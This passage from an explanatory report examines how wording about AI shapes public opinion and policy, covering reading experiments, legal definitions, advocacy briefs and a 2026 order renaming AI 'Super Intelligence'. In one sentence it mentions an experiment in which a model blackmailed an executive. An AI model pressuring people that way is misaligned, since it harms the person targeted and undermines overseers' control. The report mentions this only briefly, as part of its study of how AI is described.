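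BF₀₁ = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect)

A value of 7 means that the data are seven times as likely if the wording has no effect as they are if it has some effect. The researchers counted values above 3 as moderate evidence. To represent "some effect," they assumed that the possible effects followed a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the width of the answer scale.

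Across both technologies, the evidence favored no effect for twelve of the thirteen outcomes, with values from 3.8 to 9.2. The remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. Among people who read about language models, the average rating of AI's effect on society rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale with either wording.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and an experiment in which a model blackmailed an executive. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. So the content of a text can change some opinions in one sitting, even though a change of verbs does not.

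This is evidence against large immediate effects, but much weaker evidence against small ones. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis for each technology with a bell curve half as wide, to test for smaller effects. Only 5 of 26 results still gave moderate evidence of no effect, down from 17. The others were inconclusive or, in a couple of cases, leaned very slightly toward an effect.

Like the 2024 experiment, this one provides little evidence about whether the noun matters. Both versions of the articles use the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning," and the survey questions use "AI" throughout. Participants who read the plainer version therefore still saw two of the three terms that the Center gave up, as well as the abbreviation.

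### Who gets the blame

The articles about recommendation systems come closest to Tucker's rule that writers should attribute agency to people. The human-like version describes the systems as "smart engines" that make predictions, while the plainer version describes them as sets of algorithms that "companies use to make predictions."

To measure responsibility, Hou and colleagues described harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least (3). The wording made no detectable difference. Across both technologies, the Bayes factors favored no effect by between 6 and 7 to 1 for the user and the developer, and by slightly more than 7 to 1 for the AI system. The developer's average rank went from 1.96 to 1.97 among people who read that companies use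 the algorithms, and from 2.01 to 2.06 among those who read the human-like wording.

This is evidence against the idea that reading a few pages of sentences with machines as their subjects leads people to blame the machine. Before reading anything, participants on average ranked the AI system as the least responsible of the three and the user as the most.

But the experiment is a weak test of whether naming a company matters. Both versions named Amazon, Netflix and other companies, and only the companies' grammatical role changed. The scenarios that followed were about other products and did not name the "developer or deployer." Someone who reads that ID.me checks the identities of benefit claimants might well blame ID.me for a wrongful rejection, and this experiment doesn't rule that out. The articles on AI's dangers did not clearly shift the responsibility rankings either, so it is uncertain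 whether any text of this length could have.

There is better evidence for explaining people's role in AI. The FrameWorks Institute ran survey experiments on a passage about how people choose and clean the data, design and test the program, and interpret the results. The passage significantly reduced the belief that AI does not need humans to function. It named no company and kept the word "AI," but it gave readers new information.

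Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the information the same, whereas Tucker's rewritten sentence about unemployment benefits adds facts. If content changes minds more than style does, adding facts is the most promising part of her policy, and replacing "machine learning" with "machine training" is one of the least promising.

### Years of exposure

All of these experiments measured reactions within a single session. Their participants had already spent years reading about machines that learn and think, and 89 percent of those in the 2026 study had used a chatbot. Reading a few more pages, whether they described the machines in plain or human terms, would do little to change the impressions already formed. The results are therefore compatible with wording having a large effect that built up long before the experiments began.

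A failure to find short-term effects is equally compatible with long exposure having an effect and with it having none, so critics of anthropomorphic language who appeal to long exposure need other evidence. A better test would assign newsletter readers to different wordings for a year, or follow a newspaper's audience after the paper changed its style rules.

People who repeatedly read descriptions of AI as human-like might also start to write that way. Hou and colleagues tested this by asking participants to describe a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading articles. They found weak evidence that the two wordings made no difference. Readers of the danger articles, however, used more human-like terms afterward. The researchers call the evidence for this increase strong, but their reported Bayes factor of 2.671 is inconclusive by their own standard.

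One of Tucker's aims was to see how the policy affected her own staff, which even a year-long study of readers would not show. Researchers would have to study the writers, for example by checking whether people who are not allowed to write "AI" find out more about the products they describe.

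## The vocabulary of laws and official documents

Officials have changed their terms for this technology several times since March 2022, and some of the changes resemble what Tucker proposed. Timing alone is weak evidence that her policy influenced them, because an office that switched from "AI" to something more specific after her essay may have had its own reasons. A citation of the essay would be stronger evidence, and a drafter's statement that it had persuaded them would be nearly conclusive.

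No such citation or statement is known for any law or official document. The closest is the Digital Government Hub's listing of Tucker's essay under "Automation + AI," a heading that contains one of the terms she gave up. The listing does not show that any government staff write differently.

### "Automated system"

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is the best candidate on timing alone. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published it in October 2022, seven months after Tucker's essay, as a set of non-binding principles on matters such as discrimination and privacy. The Blueprint mostly uses the term "automated systems," which covers almost any use of computing to make or support decisions about people.

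But the paper gave a different reason for its choice of term: definitions of AI change as quickly as the technology does, and simpler tools can do the same harm. Its term was meant to cover both a crude scoring formula and a neural network, whereas Tucker wanted writers to be specific enough that readers could tell which product they meant. The paper also kept "AI" in its title. One of its examples is a company that put "AI-powered cameras" in its delivery vans and wrongly penalized drivers when other cars cut them off. Tucker's guidelines would have required the paper to name the company and explain what the cameras did.

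Lawmakers were also using this vocabulary well before 2022. European data protection law has had rules on "automated" decisions since 1995. New York City's 2021 law on "automated employment decision tools" requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias. Its definition of a tool includes "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence," so its drafters were not avoiding Tucker's three terms either.

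In a handbook of legal definitions for Aspen Digital, a technology policy program, Garcia and Tursman trace the U.S. use of "automated decision system" mainly to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill in Congress. Its drafters defined these systems by the decisions they affect rather than by what they can do. California's privacy regulators recently took the same approach in their rules on automated decisions. Those rules came after Tucker's essay, but the 2019 bill is a likelier source of their wording.

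People whose aims were far from Tucker's have used the same approach. In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI, and according to Garcia and Tursman, their proposal used the approach of the 2019 bill. A broad term gives a law a broad reach, whether its drafters want to regulate software or prevent regulation, so a drafter may avoid "AI" without sharing any of the Center's worries about it.

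The Blueprint's wording did not become the rule in the White House that produced it, either. A year later, President Biden signed an order titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). He cited the Blueprint as a step his administration would build on, but the order used the term "AI."

### Laws that define "AI"

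The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, uses "AI system" as its central term. The European Commission had already used the general term before Tucker's essay, when it proposed a law on "artificial intelligence systems" in April 2021. The act defines AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. "Infer" is close to the kind of verb that Tucker objects to. Garcia and Tursman trace the definition to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, passed two years after Tucker's essay, also uses the OECD definition.

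These choices do not show that legislators considered Tucker's argument and rejected it. Her guidelines were for an advocacy group's reports, and they fit a statute poorly. A reporter who names ID.me and Amazon Rekognition helps readers, but a law on face matching that named them would not cover their competitors or later products, so lawmakers need some general category.

In the handbook's closing essay, however, Garcia argues that some laws about AI would work better if they never mentioned it. Discrimination, unsafe products and invasions of privacy are older than the technology, and a legislature can prohibit them whatever tool a company uses. He sees the constant trouble with defining "AI" as a sign that it is not a stable category, and points out that other terms in these laws, such as "developer" and "consequential decision," often determine who has to do what. He does not rule out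 defining AI in law.

Garcia's advice comes closer than anything else in legal drafting to dropping the term, but it leads to less description of the technology, while Tucker wants more. It also has a practical advantage that does not depend on what the public believes. After ChatGPT appeared, the OECD had to revise its definition to make sure it covered systems that generate text and images, while the 2019 bill's definition needed no change.

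### "Specific Terms for Specific Risks"

Tucker is more likely to have influenced advocacy groups, since their work resembles the Center's. In October 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (Williams and Winters, 2025), whose advice to legislators is very close to hers. It calls "AI" a marketing term "intended to imply a futuristic technology with superior 'intelligence,'" and recommends "automated systems" as a general term, with more specific names for particular kinds of system.

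Williams and Winters list about two dozen kinds of technology that people call AI, nearly all with an example, from ChatGPT to spam filters and Google Maps. The examples include Workday's résumé scanner and UnitedHealth's nH Predict, an algorithm for health care coverage. Tucker would presumably approve, because the list names products and often the companies that sell them. Williams and Winters are less careful about what the products do, and put ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunshots, under "predictive policing." A longer description might have prevented this mistake.

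Williams and Winters make a more concrete argument about legislation than Tucker does. They write that legislators would not apply the same safety rules to children's bicycles and airliners just because both are vehicles, and that a pricing algorithm in a grocery store needs different rules from a chatbot that talks to children. When every proposal is called an "AI bill," companies can present a modest rule as a threat to a future cure for cancer. Williams and Winters therefore recommend laws with an obvious target, such as a ban on chatbots that conduct therapy, or a requirement that developers test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias before selling them.

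They cite no bill that failed because of the word "AI," and company lobbyists would probably oppose a costly testing rule under any name. But a legislator who knows that a bill is about résumé scanners can at least ask lobbyists who bring up cancer how it is relevant.

The brief was published more than three years after Tucker's essay and does not mention her. It quotes Hayden Field, a reporter at the *Verge*, for the remark that a better vocabulary would help. The brief does not follow the Center's practice, since it uses the terms "generative AI" and "AI developers," and EPIC's copy gives Winters's job title as Director of AI and Data Privacy. Its writers may have known the essay, but they could easily have reached the same view from their own work on bills.

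Others had already reached this conclusion. *Beyond the Buzz* (Keller, 2024) asks for clearer terms in AI policy and complains that politicians pick up the vocabulary of the loudest companies. Tech Policy Press published the article two years after it republished Tucker's essay, and the article does not mention her either.

### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

The United States is the only country whose government is known to have ordered its staff to stop saying "AI," and it did so because the term was not flattering enough. President Trump had complained about the term since July 2025, when he said he disliked "the name artificial anything" and called the technology "pure genius." Hendrix (2026) traces his later proposals in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* In December 2025 Trump suggested "supreme intelligence." On September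 22, 2026, he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents, and he hoped the world's, would say "Super Intelligence," or "SI." He added that he might or might not have the power to bring this about.

Trump also asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence." More than 50,000 votes came in, 65 percent of them for "super intelligence," according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. She reports that the order cites no other consultation.

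He signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29. Officials must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order adds that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as do statutes, which a president cannot rewrite.

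The order gives two main reasons. The first is that the name no longer fits the technology, because today's most advanced systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence." The second is that the government's vocabulary should reflect the "limitless opportunities" these systems create.

The first reason is somewhat persuasive. The name is about seventy years old, and systems that now prove theorems are doing more than imitating the people who trained them. But the order defines "Super Intelligence" as everything federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, even a spam filter. Trump used the same definition for "AI" in an order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

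"Superintelligence" also already had a meaning, as Croxton pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) the day after the speech. Researchers use it for a machine that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jason Blazakis explains that optimists expect such machines to bring great prosperity, while others fear that they could cause human extinction. He thinks Trump has entered that dispute by taking the word. Terrill reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

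This usage also creates a practical problem, because officials may soon have to write rules for machines that really do surpass people, and they have already used the obvious name for those machines to mean AI in general. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban "superintelligence." The White House writes "super intelligence" as two words, and readers who miss the difference could think his ban would cover even spam filters.

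The order's definition was provisional. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. The deadline was November 28, and no published draft is known. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the law firm Wiley (2026) pointed out to its clients that the law covers the same technologies as before until Congress acts. Wiley also warned that federal terms might come to differ from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programs, all of which still refer to AI.

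### Uneven compliance

The name spread quickly where the president's staff control the text. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026), most government websites had adopted it by early November. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms.

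Other offices were slower to adopt the order's wording. The Pentagon used the old terminology to announce a project one day after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services did not use the new term in its press releases, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview on October 3. Even the White House page with the *Fact Sheet* (2026) about the order had the menu entries "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov."

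*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes officials as "mostly compliant" by December, but its examples show where the old term survives. The State Department introduces Pax Silica, its program to strengthen the technology's supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence," then uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science," but half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. One is MAESTRO, short for "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization." Staff can easily change a headline, but an acronym belongs to the research team and no longer spells its word if someone replaces a letter.

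Some people outside the executive branch adopted the new term voluntarily. Hendrix reports that Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the term on a call with investors. Both run companies with a lot at stake in Washington. Trump had called people who kept the old name "THE ENEMY!" and had criticized the *Wall Street Journal* for using it. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review* raised the concern that the new term had become a test of political loyalty. If so, executives' use of it is little evidence that they find it clearer.

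California's government refused. Governor Gavin Newsom had issued an order on September 18 that used "AI" as a matter of course, as State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) shows. On September 30 he signed another, which commits state agencies to the term "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government uses. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the second order as "declaring the obvious." Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that Congress would not say "SI" either, except about a language model at or near superintelligence.

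After about ten weeks, Trump's question to the United Nations has a partial answer. A president can change what agencies print on new documents and make the old word awkward for companies that depend on his goodwill, but he cannot change statutes, state governments or the speech of his own defense secretary nearly as fast. This is fair evidence that "AI" is entrenched, though ten weeks is a short trial. Officials might get used to the new term if Congress wrote it into law, and a later president could reverse the order.

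### How the order differs from Tucker's policy

Tucker, Bender and Quintarelli are not known to have responded to the order, but they might object to it. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. Tucker's objection is that the whole phrase "artificial intelligence" glamorizes the technology, and "super" would add to the glamour.

Tucker did not want to create taboos, whereas Trump created one for the entire executive branch. Officials can follow his rule without learning anything about the technology. Under it, Tucker's example sentence about unemployment benefits would have "SI" in place of "AI," and the claimant would still not have heard of ID.me.

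The order supports Tucker's suspicion that powerful institutions prefer impressive language, since a government has stated in writing that it chose a name to convey the technology's "promise." It fits her account of the history less well, because this time the president chose the name and executives adopted it afterward.
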